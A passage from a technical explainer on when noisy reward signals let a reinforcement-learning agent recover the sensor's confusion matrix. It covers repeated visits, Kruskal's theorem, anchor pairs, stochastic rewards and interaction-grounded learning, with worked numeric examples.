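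*BayesPath* (2026), a system for analysing pathology slides, uses a modified version of the single-matrix model. A model labels each slide once per view, and its labels for a slide together count as one observation. Many matching labels therefore can't make the system nearly certain of a slide's category. This limits the harm from repeated errors but discards evidence if the errors are independent. The system compensates in part by starting with a separate estimate for each slide instead of the same category shares for all slides.

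An agent also cannot tell from soft guesses which group of pairs is the high one. If it swaps the high and low labels on every pair, replaces FP with 1 − FN, and replaces FN with 1 − FP, the observed readings are exactly as probable as before. The rates FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3, with J at 0.6, therefore fit the readings exactly as well as FP = 0.7 and FN = 0.9, with J at −0.6. If the true rates are 0.7 and 0.9, EM will still normally settle on 0.1 and 0.3 when it starts from a majority vote.

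To choose between the two, an agent needs another assumption or more information. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for a statistical programming language, recommends a prior that favours "better-than-chance annotators over random or adversarial ones". *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two language models using EM, which starts from a prior of this kind and 400 human-labelled examples. The human labels show which category is which, but they are ground truth. In *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers*, Yu, Ding and Bach (2022) prove that swapped labels are the only ambiguity in a related model with several labellers, under mild conditions and for almost all parameter values.

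## When do noisy rewards determine the matrix uniquely?

Majority voting and EM always return a confusion matrix, but a different matrix might explain the observed rewards equally well. The matrix is identifiable if, given unlimited data, only one matrix fits the distribution of observed rewards. If two matrices produce the same distribution, no method can distinguish them, even with more observations of the same kind.

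Everything below assumes class-conditional noise and deterministic true rewards. If the true rewards are stochastic, the observed rewards at one state-action pair can come from several true reward levels, and the argument no longer holds.

### Repeated visits as grouped samples

A pair with a deterministic reward has the same true level on every visit, so all its readings are independent draws from one row of C. In the running example, with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3, each reading is 1 with probability 0.7 at a high pair and 0.1 at a low pair. The agent knows that all of a pair's readings come from the same row, but not which row it is.

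Statisticians call such data grouped samples from a mixture. A mixture model picks one of several probability distributions, called components, at random and then draws an observation from it. A grouped sample contains several independent draws from the same component, like the words of a document on one unnamed topic. Here, the rewards observed for each state-action pair form a group, and each row of C is a component. The probability of picking a row is the share of pairs at that row's true reward level.

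The theorems on grouped samples come from statistics and are not about rewards. Applying them to a confusion matrix is an inference, but it needs no assumptions beyond those above.

With one visit per pair, the agent learns only how often it observes each level overall. For two levels, this is just the share of 1s, and one number cannot determine three unknowns (FP, FN and the share of high pairs). Repeated visits add information because they show how often readings at the same pair agree.

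### Solving for two error rates

Suppose 40% of pairs have a high true reward, and the agent has visited a huge number of pairs three times each. It doesn't know the 40% or either error rate, but it can measure three frequencies:

- A single reading is 1 with frequency 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.
- Two readings at the same pair are both 1 with frequency 0.4 × 0.7² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.202.
- Three readings at the same pair are all 1 with frequency 0.4 × 0.7³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.1378.

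If t is a pair's probability of giving a 1, these frequencies are the first three moments of t, the averages of t, t² and t³ over all pairs.

There are only two possible values of t, namely 1 − FN and FP. Call their sum S and their product P. Both values then solve the equation t² − St + P = 0, so t² = St − P at every pair. Averaging this over all pairs gives

0.202 = 0.34S − P.

Multiplying by t before averaging gives t³ = St² − Pt, and so

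0.1378 = 0.202S − 0.34P.

The solution is S = 0.8 and P = 0.07. The two probabilities are therefore the roots of

t² − 0.8t + 0.07 = 0,

which are 0.7 and 0.1. If 0.7 belongs to the high pairs, FN is 0.3 and FP is 0.1. The share of high pairs must then be 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The agent can estimate the matrix without guessing the true reward of any pair. A pair with readings 1, 0, 0 has a 34% chance of having a high true reward, but this uncertainty doesn't harm the estimate. Taking a majority vote on the same readings would give a biased estimate no matter how many pairs the agent visited.

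The method fails if t is the same at every pair, because the two equations then become identical. The variance of t across pairs is π(1 − π)J², where π is the share of high pairs, so it is zero if J = 0 or if all pairs have the same true level. Here the variance is 0.202 − 0.34² = 0.0864.

In *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) use these frequencies to study mislabelled images. Each image usually has only one label, so they borrow the labels of its two nearest neighbours and assume all three images belong to the same class. They look for the matrix that best fits the frequencies of single labels, pairs and triples.

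### Why two visits are too few

With two visits per pair, the agent has only the frequencies 0.34 and 0.202. Many combinations of error rates fit both exactly:

| Share of high pairs | FN | FP | J | Frequency of three 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.173 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.150 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.138 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.127 |
| 0.57 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.120 |

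Every share between those in the first and last rows of the table also has a solution. A third visit determines which solution is correct, because each one implies a different frequency of three 1s.

Choosing the wrong solution can change the policy. Suppose the agent chooses a share of 0.5, with FN = 0.366 and FP = 0.046. After the correction, a true 0 averages 0.09 and a true 1 averages 1.11. In the earlier choice between a one-step job and 20 useless steps, the useless policy then collects about 1.8, which is more than the job earns.

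EM has the same limitation. In the previous section it recovered an error rate of 0.3 from three visits per pair. With two visits, all the solutions in the table would make the readings equally probable, and EM would stop at whichever one its starting values led to.

More reward levels do not change this. With M levels there are M² − 1 unknowns, counting the shares, while two visits provide only M(M + 1)/2 − 1 independent frequencies. The pendulum task has 17 levels, which gives 288 unknowns and 152 frequencies. Three visits provide 968 frequencies. But having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique answer, so the general case needs a theorem.

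### How many visits are enough

The number of visits required depends on how the rows of C relate to one another. Without assuming anything about the components, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that groups of 2m − 1 observations identify any mixture of m components, and that for every m there is a mixture for which 2m − 2 observations are too few.

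For example, suppose the true reward has three levels but the sensor can report only 0 or 1. There are five unknowns: the probability of a 1 at each level and the shares of two of the levels. The order of the readings carries no information, so n visits provide only n independent frequencies, and the agent needs five visits.

For 17 levels, the general rule requires 33 visits to each pair. Vandermeulen and Scott show in *An operator theoretic approach to nonparametric mixture models* (2019) that groups of three samples are enough for any number of components if the components are linearly independent, meaning that no component is a weighted sum of the others. The rows of a square matrix are linearly independent exactly when the matrix is invertible. So if C is invertible and every reward level occurs, three visits to each pair determine the rows of C, given unlimited pairs.

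Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, prefer the 2m − 1 rule for image labels. They object that the three-label result requires an invertible matrix, a condition whose meaning for a human annotator is unclear. Their rule would require 1,999 labels per image for a dataset with 1,000 classes, so they generate the extra labels from similar images. The objection to invertibility is weaker for rewards, because the surrogate reward already requires C to be invertible.

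The same 2019 paper shows that groups of two are enough if the components are jointly irreducible, meaning that no weighted sum of them with a negative weight is a valid probability distribution. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) explains that this condition holds if each component can produce some observation that the others cannot.

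Suppose a grader with three verdicts marks wrong answers "fail" 60% of the time and "unsure" 40% of the time, and right answers "pass" 70% of the time and "unsure" 30% of the time. An answer that gets one "fail" must be wrong, so among answers whose first verdict is "fail", the second is "fail" 60% of the time and "unsure" 40% of the time. These frequencies give the matrix's entire row for wrong answers.

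The two-visit result does not apply to an ordinary noisy confusion matrix. In the running example, 1.1 times the high row minus 0.1 times the low row gives probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76, which is a valid distribution, so the rows are not jointly irreducible. An invertible square matrix has jointly irreducible rows only if each row has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, in which case the readings have no random errors. Two visits can help only if the sensor has more possible readings than there are true levels, as the grader does.

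There are also cases between full independence and no assumption at all. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, prove that if every set of k components is linearly independent, the required number of observations is

(2m − 1) / (k − 1),

rounded up, and that no smaller number works in general. For 17 true levels:

| Largest k for which every k rows are independent | Visits per pair |
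|---|---|
| 2 | 33 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 17 | 3 |

Any two different rows are linearly independent, so k is at least 2. A sensor with only five possible readings limits k to 5, and rows drawn at random reach that limit with probability 1. Nine visits would then identify the table, but the agent generally could not use it to correct readings one by one, because five surrogate values would have to satisfy 17 equations, one for each true level, and these generally have no exact solution. The agent would instead have to work out the level of each pair from many readings.

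### Kruskal's theorem

These numbers follow from a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. It concerns a hidden variable that takes each of m values with positive probability, and p observations that are independent given its value. Each observation has its own table, in which each row gives the outcome probabilities for one hidden value.

The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest k for which every set of k rows is linearly independent. The original theorem covers three observations, and a later extension covers any larger number. The observations determine all the tables and the probabilities of the hidden values, apart from the names of those values, if the Kruskal ranks add up to at least

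2m + p − 1.

For rewards, the hidden variable is a pair's true level and each visit to the pair gives one observation, so every table is C. If C is invertible, its Kruskal rank is m. Three visits then give a total of 3m, which is at least the required 2m + 2 when there are two or more levels. For a general Kruskal rank k, the condition pk ≥ 2m + p − 1 rearranges to p ≥ (2m − 1)/(k − 1), the bound in the table above. If two rows of C are identical, the observed rewards can't distinguish those two levels. In that case k is 1, and no number of visits meets the condition.

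Two visits to a pair give a total of 2m, one short of the 2m + 1 that Kruskal's condition requires. This doesn't prove that two visits are too few, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For noisy labels, *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) uses Kruskal's theorem to show that three independent labels are enough if the matrix is invertible. It also proves that fewer than three cannot guarantee a unique answer, because different matrices can produce the same distribution of two labels.

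### Recovering a larger matrix

With more than two levels, the quadratic equation becomes an eigenvalue problem. The agent makes two square tables from its triples of readings. Entry (j, k) of table A is the share of triples whose first reading is j and second is k. The agent makes table B the same way, but counts only the triples whose third reading is a chosen level l.

Let D be the diagonal matrix with the share of pairs at each true level, and L the diagonal matrix with the probability that each true level reads as l. Then

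A = CᵀDC and B = CᵀDLC.

If C is invertible and every level occurs, A is also invertible, and

A⁻¹B = C⁻¹LC.

The agent can compute the left side from its readings. The eigenvalues of this product are the entries of L, which form column l of C. Its eigenvectors are the columns of C⁻¹, up to scale. Since each row of C sums to 1, the columns of C⁻¹ add up to a column of 1s, which fixes the scale. The agent thus obtains C⁻¹, which it needs for the surrogate reward.

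If two true levels are equally likely to read as l, two eigenvalues coincide and the eigenvectors are not unique. A weighted combination of the B tables for several values of l solves this problem. In the two-level example, A and B are

| | second reading 0 | second reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A, first reading 0** | 0.522 | 0.138 |
| **A, first reading 1** | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| **B, first reading 0** | 0.0738 | 0.0642 |
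| **B, first reading 1** | 0.0642 | 0.1378 |

with l = 1. The eigenvalues of A⁻¹B solve t² − 0.8t + 0.07 = 0, as before.

Zhu and colleagues prove uniqueness by a related method. They use the frequencies of pairs and triples to derive a set of quadratic equations that every row of the matrix must satisfy. If the matrix is invertible, the equations have exactly as many solutions as there are classes, so the matrix is unique except for the order of its rows.

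### Which row belongs to which level

The quadratic has roots 0.7 and 0.1 but doesn't determine which belongs to the high pairs. EM leaves the same ambiguity, and no number of visits removes it.

A suitable constraint removes the ambiguity, so Nguyen and colleagues consider it harmless in practice. But the choice of constraint is critical for an agent, because swapping the matrix's rows reverses the corrected rewards.

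With two levels, assuming that J is positive is enough, because the row with the higher probability of a 1 then belongs to the high level. This is equivalent to assuming that the two error rates sum to less than 1, which Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) call a standard condition in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*. This assumption is much weaker than knowing the true reward of any pair, but it can't be inferred from the readings alone.

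With M levels, the matrix's rows can be ordered in M! ways. Diagonal dominance selects one order, because the largest entry in each row then marks that row's level. Zhu and colleagues use this to prove that a matrix that is both invertible and diagonally dominant is unique, including the order of its rows.

Majority voting also relies on diagonal dominance, but uses it to estimate the true reward of each pair. The moment method uses it only to name the rows, and a weaker assumption is sometimes enough for that. For example, with two levels, FP = 0.6 and FN = 0, J is 0.4 and the moment method recovers both rates, while majority voting eventually assigns "high" to every pair.

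The earlier sensor that read 1.5 as 0 on 60% of visits is another example. Its rows are

| | observed 0 | observed 1 | observed 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **true 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **true 1.5** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Majority voting fails here, but three visits per pair determine all three rows because the matrix is invertible. We cannot use diagonal dominance to match the rows to reward levels, since two rows have their largest entry in the first column. We can match them if we assume only that the sensor sometimes reads each level correctly. Only the last row gives a reading of 1.5 nonzero probability, so it must belong to level 1.5. Of the other two, only the middle row gives a reading of 1 nonzero probability, so it belongs to level 1 and the remaining row belongs to level 0.

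Ordering the rows by their average reading is riskier, because a higher reward can have a lower average reading. When the same sensor misread 1.5 on only 40% of visits, the average reading was 0.9 for a true reward of 1.5 and 1 for a true reward of 1. An agent that ordered the rows this way would swap those two, even though the matrix is diagonally dominant.

### Levels that never occur

Kruskal's theorem requires every hidden value to occur, and some tasks do not meet this condition. On CartPole, every step has a true reward of +1. If the sensor flips 30% of rewards, every state-action pair gives a +1 with probability 0.7, and the variance of t is zero. The agent can then learn only the row of the matrix for a true reward of +1.

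It also cannot determine which row it has learned. All pairs could be high with an FN of 0.3, or all could be low with an FP of 0.7. Assuming that J is positive doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because some value of the unseen error rate makes J positive in either case. Assuming diagonal dominance rules out an FP of 0.7 and so identifies the row. But if the actual flip rate is 0.7, this assumption gives the wrong answer, as it does in majority voting.

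A missing row does no harm as long as its reward level does not occur, because any surrogate values that average correctly for each level that does occur will work. It becomes a problem when a better policy reaches a new level. An agent that has never reached a goal worth 1.5 has no row for 1.5, so its correction may badly distort the first rewards it receives there.

### Many pairs or many visits

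Many visits to just two pairs can also identify the matrix, provided that one pair is at each true level. The agent described earlier observed a high reward on 70% of visits to pair A and on 10% of visits to pair B. With unlimited visits, these frequencies are exact. Since they differ and the true rewards are deterministic, A and B must have different true levels. If J is positive, A is high and B is low, so FN is 0.3 and FP is 0.1.

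With this approach, C doesn't need an inverse; its rows only have to differ, because each pair's frequencies converge to one row. But the agent must find a pair at every level and return to it many times. Three visits per pair are enough to recover the matrix if there are very many pairs, although the agent never learns the level of most of them. Two visits per pair are not enough, even with unlimited pairs.

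Vandermeulen and Scott note that earlier guarantees for grouped data usually required the groups to grow without limit or the mixture to have special properties. They prove that a fixed group size can be enough. They also warn that methods which split larger groups into pairs or triples may lose information. Triples still determine the matrix when C is invertible, but they might not for the five-reading sensor with 17 levels, even if the agent had visited every state-action pair nine times.

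A fourth visit provides a way to check whether t takes only two values across pairs. In the two-level example, four readings at a pair should all be 1 with frequency 0.8 × 0.1378 − 0.07 × 0.202 = 0.0961. If t takes more than two values but has the same first three moments, this frequency must be higher. The check can therefore detect a sensor that makes more errors at some high pairs than at others. More generally, four visits with linearly independent rows rule out every alternative explanation, including those with additional hidden levels.

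The moment method also needs independent errors. If a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response, the method estimates both error rates as zero, as majority voting and EM do. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for images with several related labels. Three noisy labels are enough to determine the error rates of one of them if the other two are independent given its true value, but not if they are dependent.

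The agent's behaviour can also bias the groups. If it visits each pair once and returns twice more only when the first reading is 1, every triple starts with a 1. In the running example, the average reading would be 0.729 and the frequency of two 1s would be 0.531, just below 0.729². No error rates can produce this combination. An agent can avoid this by deciding in advance to visit each pair three times, or by discarding the first reading and making three further visits whatever they show.

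## Why does it matter that the true reward is deterministic, and what can replace that assumption?

The methods described so far treat any variation in a pair's readings as sensor error, which is correct only if the pair's true reward never varies. Wang and colleagues point out that if the true reward does vary, as with a customer's clicks on an advertisement, an agent cannot tell a noisy environment from a clean one whose rewards vary in the same proportions.

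### Why more visits do not help

With levels 0 and 1, let m be a pair's true mean, which is the probability that its true reward is 1 on any one visit. Its observed mean, q, is then

q = FP + J × m.

On every visit, the environment draws a new true reward and the sensor makes a new, independent error. The readings therefore behave like flips of a coin that lands on 1 with probability q. For example, the probability of seven 1s followed by three 0s is q⁷(1 − q)³, whatever values of FP, FN and m produced q. With more visits we can estimate q more precisely, but we learn nothing else about the pair.

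Liu and colleagues give an example for noisy labels that also applies directly to rewards. If a pair's true reward is always 1 and both error rates are 0.3, its observed mean is 0.7. The observed mean is also 0.7 if the true reward is 1 on 70% of visits, the false-negative rate is 0.1 and the false-positive rate is 0.233.

Comparing pairs narrows the possibilities but still leaves infinitely many. Suppose the agent knows every pair's observed mean exactly, and the means range from 0.2 to 0.8. Choose any FP and any FN between 0 and 0.2, and give each pair the true mean (q − FP)/J. These true means all lie between 0 and 1, so they describe a possible environment, and it produces exactly the same readings. Here are five such explanations for pairs with observed means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8:

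| FP | FN | J | True means of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0, 0.375, 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25, 0.625, 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The confusion matrix is therefore not identifiable, and the readings only put limits on the error rates. Since a true mean cannot be below 0 or above 1, no observed mean can be below FP or above 1 − FN when J is positive. This gives

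- 0 ≤ FP ≤ lowest observed mean
- 0 ≤ FN ≤ 1 − highest observed mean.

Every combination within these limits fits the readings, so no method can tighten the limits without another assumption. The limits determine the matrix only if the readings are always 0 for one pair and always 1 for another, in which case the sensor is perfect. If J could be negative, error rates between 0.8 and 1 would also fit the example.

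Deterministic rewards remove the ambiguity because m is then either 0 or 1, so every observed mean equals either FP or 1 − FN. An agent can partly test this assumption. If the observed means take three or more values, as in the table, the rewards cannot be deterministic unless the noise varies between pairs. But two values don't prove that the rewards are deterministic. A perfect sensor recording clicks on two advertisements with click rates of 0.7 and 0.1 would produce the same readings as the running example, where FN is 0.3 and FP is 0.1.

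The same ambiguity exists with more levels. Suppose C is the product of two confusion matrices, as if the reward passed through two noisy sensors in turn. The agent cannot tell whether the first stage is sensor noise or part of the environment's own randomness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* to explain why identifying a label-noise matrix requires further assumptions.

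### When the ambiguity changes the best policy

With two levels, positive J and episodes of equal length, every explanation that fits the readings ranks the policies in the same order as their observed totals. The ambiguity therefore doesn't stop the agent from finding the best policy, although the agent still doesn't know how much true reward it earns.

This is no longer true if episodes vary in length. In the earlier choice, the sensor reads 1 on 70% of attempts at a one-step job and on 10% of visits to each of 20 other steps. If the true rewards are deterministic, the job is worth 1 and the 20 steps are worth 0. If the sensor is perfect, the job is worth 0.7 and the 20 steps are worth 2 in total, but an agent using the moment method would still value the 20 steps at 0 and choose the worse policy.

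The right choice depends on whether FP is above or below 0.068, and the readings show only that it lies between 0 and 0.1. FN does not affect the choice because it changes only J, which rescales both totals equally.

With reward levels 0, 1 and 1.5, even a choice between two actions can be ambiguous. Suppose one action always gives 1, and the sensor reads 1.5 on 60% of visits to the other and 0 on the rest. If the sensor misreads 1.5 as 0 at rate x, the second action's average true reward is 0.9/(1 − x), and every x from 0 to 0.4 fits the readings. At x = 0, the average is 0.9, so the first action is better. The second is better when x is above 0.1, and at x = 0.4 its true reward is always 1.5.

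*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "partial identifiability" for cases where several rewards are equally plausible given the feedback. An agent can still choose safely if all the plausible rewards favour the same policy. Otherwise it needs another assumption or another kind of data.

### Anchor pairs

An anchor pair is a state-action pair whose true reward is always at one level. If the agent knows an anchor for each level, the rewards it observes at each anchor directly give that level's row of the matrix, however random the true rewards are elsewhere. But naming a particular pair as an anchor uses ground truth about that pair.

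A weaker assumption is that the pairs include some anchors. With two levels and positive J, the pair with the highest observed mean must then be a high anchor, and the pair with the lowest must be a low one. Both error rates therefore equal their upper limits, which are both 0.2 in the example. Deterministic rewards are the special case in which every pair is an anchor.

A low anchor alone is enough to rank policies when there are two reward levels, because FN only rescales the totals. An agent that knew of one action that never earns true reward could measure FP from it and then choose correctly between the job and the 20 steps. But the anchor must have the same error rate as the other pairs. A verifier that rejects every blank answer may still accept plausible wrong ones, so using blank answers as the anchor would underestimate FP.

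If the anchors don't exist, the estimate is wrong, and the agent can't detect the error from the observed rewards. Suppose FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.3, but even the least rewarding pair has a true reward of 1 on 10% of visits. The agent observes a mean of 0.16 for this pair and takes that to be FP. Twenty steps at this pair have a true total of 2, but the corrected total is 0, so the agent prefers a one-step task worth 1.

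With three or more levels, finding the anchors is harder. *Dual T* (2020), a paper on noisy image labels, notes that the usual search, which picks the example with the highest observed probability of each label, has been proven to work only for two classes. The search can fail even if the anchors exist and the matrix is diagonally dominant. Suppose a sensor reads a true 0 as 0 on 55% of visits and as 1 on 45%. It reads a true 1 as 1 on only 40% of visits, and as 0 or 1.5 on 30% each. The pair with the most readings of 1 may then be one whose true reward is always 0, and the agent would use that pair's reading frequencies as the row for level 1.

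The search also tends to pick pairs whose observed rewards are high by chance. If ten pairs each have an expected observed reward of 0.8 and the agent visits each 20 times, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one gives a reward of 1 on 19 or more visits. Estimating FN from that pair would give 0.05 or less instead of 0.2. For image labels, *Dual T* reduces this kind of error by splitting the matrix into two factors and estimating one of them from counts of predicted and observed labels, which are less error-prone than a classifier's estimated probabilities.

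### Choosing the noisiest explanation

An agent can also choose between whole explanations of the data instead of searching for anchors. With three reward levels, each pair's true reward distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners represent rewards that are always 0, always 1 and always 1.5. Noise maps this triangle to a smaller one inside it, whose corners are the rows of C, so every observed distribution lies inside the smaller triangle. The agent sees only the observed distributions, and many different triangles could enclose them.

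Li and colleagues choose the smallest triangle. They jointly train a neural network that predicts each image's true label distribution and a matrix that converts this prediction into a distribution of noisy labels. During training, they penalise the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which measures the triangle's size. They prove that this recovers the correct matrix, given enough data, if the true distributions are "sufficiently scattered". With three levels, this means roughly that the area spanned by the true distributions must contain the largest circle that fits inside the original triangle.

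Anchors at all three corners satisfy this condition, but they are not necessary. Six pairs can be enough if each splits its visits between two levels and together they cover all six ways of choosing the more common and the less common level. The more common level must occur on more than two-thirds of each pair's visits, so a 70–30 split works, but a 60–40 split puts the points too close to the centre.

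This relaxation doesn't help with two levels, because the triangle becomes a line segment and the sufficiently scattered condition holds only if there is an anchor at each end. The smallest segment that contains observed means from 0.2 to 0.8 again gives FP = FN = 0.2.

In *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) choose the explanation in which the true distributions differ most, because noise can only make distributions more alike. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which for two levels is the difference between the means. In the example, the gap between the highest and lowest true means is 0.6 if the sensor is perfect and 1 if both error rates are 0.2, so the method estimates both error rates as 0.2. They prove that the estimate converges to the correct matrix if the data contain an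 anchor for every class, though the method doesn't need to locate the anchors.

With two levels, all three approaches therefore give the same answer and fail in the same cases. In *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning*, Lin, Pi and colleagues describe methods with and without anchors as versions of a single search for the smallest matrix that encloses the data.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives a theoretical argument for choosing the noisiest explanation. It studies rules for removing noise from two-class data. A rule must work on any two distinct observed distributions, treat the classes symmetrically, and give noise estimates that change smoothly with the noise. It must also be stable, meaning that if it accepts some data as clean and a little noise is then added, it recovers the clean data. The paper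 proves that only one rule meets all four requirements, and that rule attributes as much as possible to noise. A rule that always assumes a perfect sensor is not stable because it never removes any noise.

These are reasonable requirements for a general-purpose rule but not evidence about any particular sensor. If the sensor is perfect and click rates range from 0.2 to 0.8 across advertisements, the rule still estimates both error rates at 0.2.

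In experiments on images, these methods often recovered the matrix well. Zhang and colleagues relabeled 40% of each class in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, as one other class. One version of their method misplaced an average of 1.6% of the probability in each row of the matrix. A method that searches for anchors misplaced 39%, only slightly better than assuming no noise. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a second version of their method misplaced 22% with no added noise, compared with 1.6% for the first version.

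Li and colleagues report an estimation error of about 0.25 on CIFAR-100 with 45% of labels changed in a similar way, compared with about 0.75 for earlier methods. But most images in these datasets have one definite class, so the tests resemble deterministic rewards more than they resemble customers' clicks.

### Several readings of the same event

An agent can separate random rewards from sensor errors if it can read the same event more than once. Revisiting a state-action pair is not enough, because the environment draws a new true reward each time. If three sensors record whether one customer clicked, there is only one true reward, so any disagreement between them must come from sensor error.

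Suppose a pair's true reward is 1 on half of its visits, with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3. Its observed mean is 0.4. The table compares readings from separate visits with repeated readings of a single event:

| Frequency | Separate visits | Same event |
|---|---|---|
| One reading is 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two readings are both 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Three readings are all 1 | 0.064 | 0.172 |

The first column contains only powers of 0.4, so it adds nothing to the observed mean. The second column contains the information the agent needs. The equations from the previous section become

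0.25 = 0.4S − P and 0.172 = 0.25S − 0.4P,

which give S = 0.8 and P = 0.07 as before, and so FN = 0.3 and FP = 0.1 if J is positive. If the sensor were perfect and customers clicked on 40% of visits, the readings of each event would always agree. All three frequencies would be 0.4, and the same equations would give error rates of 0.

The method is the same as before, but each group of readings now comes from one event instead of one pair. A single pair is therefore enough if its true reward varies. Randomness in the true reward helps here, because a pair whose true reward is always 1 provides no information about FP. Similarly, the three-label theorem of Liu and colleagues applies to a single instance if every true label is possible for it.

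Two readings per event are enough if the error rates are the same at every pair and the agent can compare two pairs with different true means. Suppose a second pair pays 1 on 20% of visits. One reading of an event there is 1 with frequency 0.22, and two readings are both 1 with frequency 0.106. The two pairs then give

0.25 = 0.4S − P and 0.106 = 0.22S − P,

which again give S = 0.8 and P = 0.07. In terms of Kruskal's theorem, the identity of the pair acts as a third observation. Under class-conditional noise, it is independent of both readings once the true reward is fixed.

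As with repeated visits, the errors must be independent. If glare makes three cameras at the same angle miss an event, the agent will count their agreement as evidence that they are right. Several verifiers likewise help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The event must also remain available for checking, which is easy for a written answer but often impossible for a moment in a robot's movement.

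### Feedback that depends only on the reward

A signal other than a reward can serve as the second reading of the same event. For example, a customer's tone of voice works if it depends only on whether the customer is satisfied and its errors are independent of the reward sensor's. Kruskal's theorem allows each observation to have its own confusion matrix, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance how tone relates to satisfaction. With two reward levels, the agent can identify both matrices from the tone and the noisy reward if it can compare pairs with different true means, neither signal is pure noise, and it knows which level is which.

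*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced a setting in which the agent has no reward reading at all. The agent sees a context, takes one action and receives a feedback signal, such as a gesture or a brain recording. A hidden reward of 0 or 1, which may be stochastic, determines the distribution of the feedback. The key assumption is that, given the reward, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action, which is the same condition as class-conditional noise.

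The agent learns a policy together with a decoder, a function that converts feedback into a number between 0 and 1. It looks for the combination that most increases the decoded reward compared with choosing actions at random. Because the feedback depends only on the true reward,

decoded gain = J × (true value of the policy − true value of random play),

where J is now the decoder's average output when the true reward is 1, minus its average output when the true reward is 0. Subtracting the result of random play cancels the constant FP. Any decoder with positive J therefore ranks the policies correctly.

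The agent could still learn to prefer the worst policy, because an inverted decoder has negative J and makes that policy look best. Xie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that random play rarely succeeds. If one of ten actions is correct, random play earns 0.1, so the inverted solution has a decoded gain of at most 0.1. The correct solution has a gain of 0.9 × J, which is larger if the best decoder's J is above about 0.11. With only two actions, random play earns at least half as much as the best policy, so the assumption always fails.

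In a test of the method on handwritten digits, the agent had to name the digit in an image. Its feedback was a picture of a 1 if it was right and a picture of a 0 if it was wrong. The agent reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for an agent that saw the true reward.

The agent's ability to act matters because sorting the feedback into groups may not reveal which group means success. Xie and colleagues imagine ten versions of the task. In each version, a different digit signals a correct answer, and a wrong answer produces one of the other nine at random. When the agent answers at random, every digit appears 10% of the time in all ten versions. But if it learns to answer correctly, the digit that signals success appears every time.

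Interaction-grounded learning finds a good policy but does not generally recover FP and FN. If the feedback is only a noisy reward of 0 or 1, the method determines only the sign of J. The original setting also has one action per episode, so it avoids the problem of episodes that vary in length.

The assumption about feedback is plausible for a smart speaker whose user has personal ways of expressing approval, but Xie and colleagues consider it unreasonable for raw brain recordings, in which each signal is correlated with earlier ones. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) adds a term to the decoder's training that enforces the assumption.

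Other researchers have relaxed this assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows the feedback to depend on the action as well as the reward, and *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) allows the feedback to depend on the context, since different users may react differently to the same outcome.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to multi-step tasks with a stochastic reward at the end. Its guarantee requires a decoder that can recover the reward exactly from the feedback, the context and the final state. A noisy 0/1 reward fails this requirement because the same observed value can come from either true reward level.

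They also need to know the average reward in any final state where all actions are equally good. The feedback in such a state has the same distribution whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot tell whether the state is always good or always bad, or how it compares with other states. For a conversational agent stuck answering "I don't know", they suggest that the designer set the value to 0.

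## How many samples does recovery take?

The uniqueness results assume unlimited data. With limited data, an agent needs more samples when rewards are noisy, even if it knows C, because corrected rewards vary more than true ones. An agent that doesn't know C must also estimate it, and the number of samples this takes depends on whether the agent has labels and how often it can return to the same state-action pair.

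### Learning with a known matrix

Wang and colleagues bound the number of samples an agent needs when C is known. They analyse phased Q-learning, in which the agent can query a simulator with any state-action pair and receive a next state and a noisy reward. In each of T phases, it queries every pair m times, converts the rewards to surrogate rewards, and uses the results to update its estimate of each state's value.

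With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best from every state. Up to a constant factor, the number of requests it needs is at most

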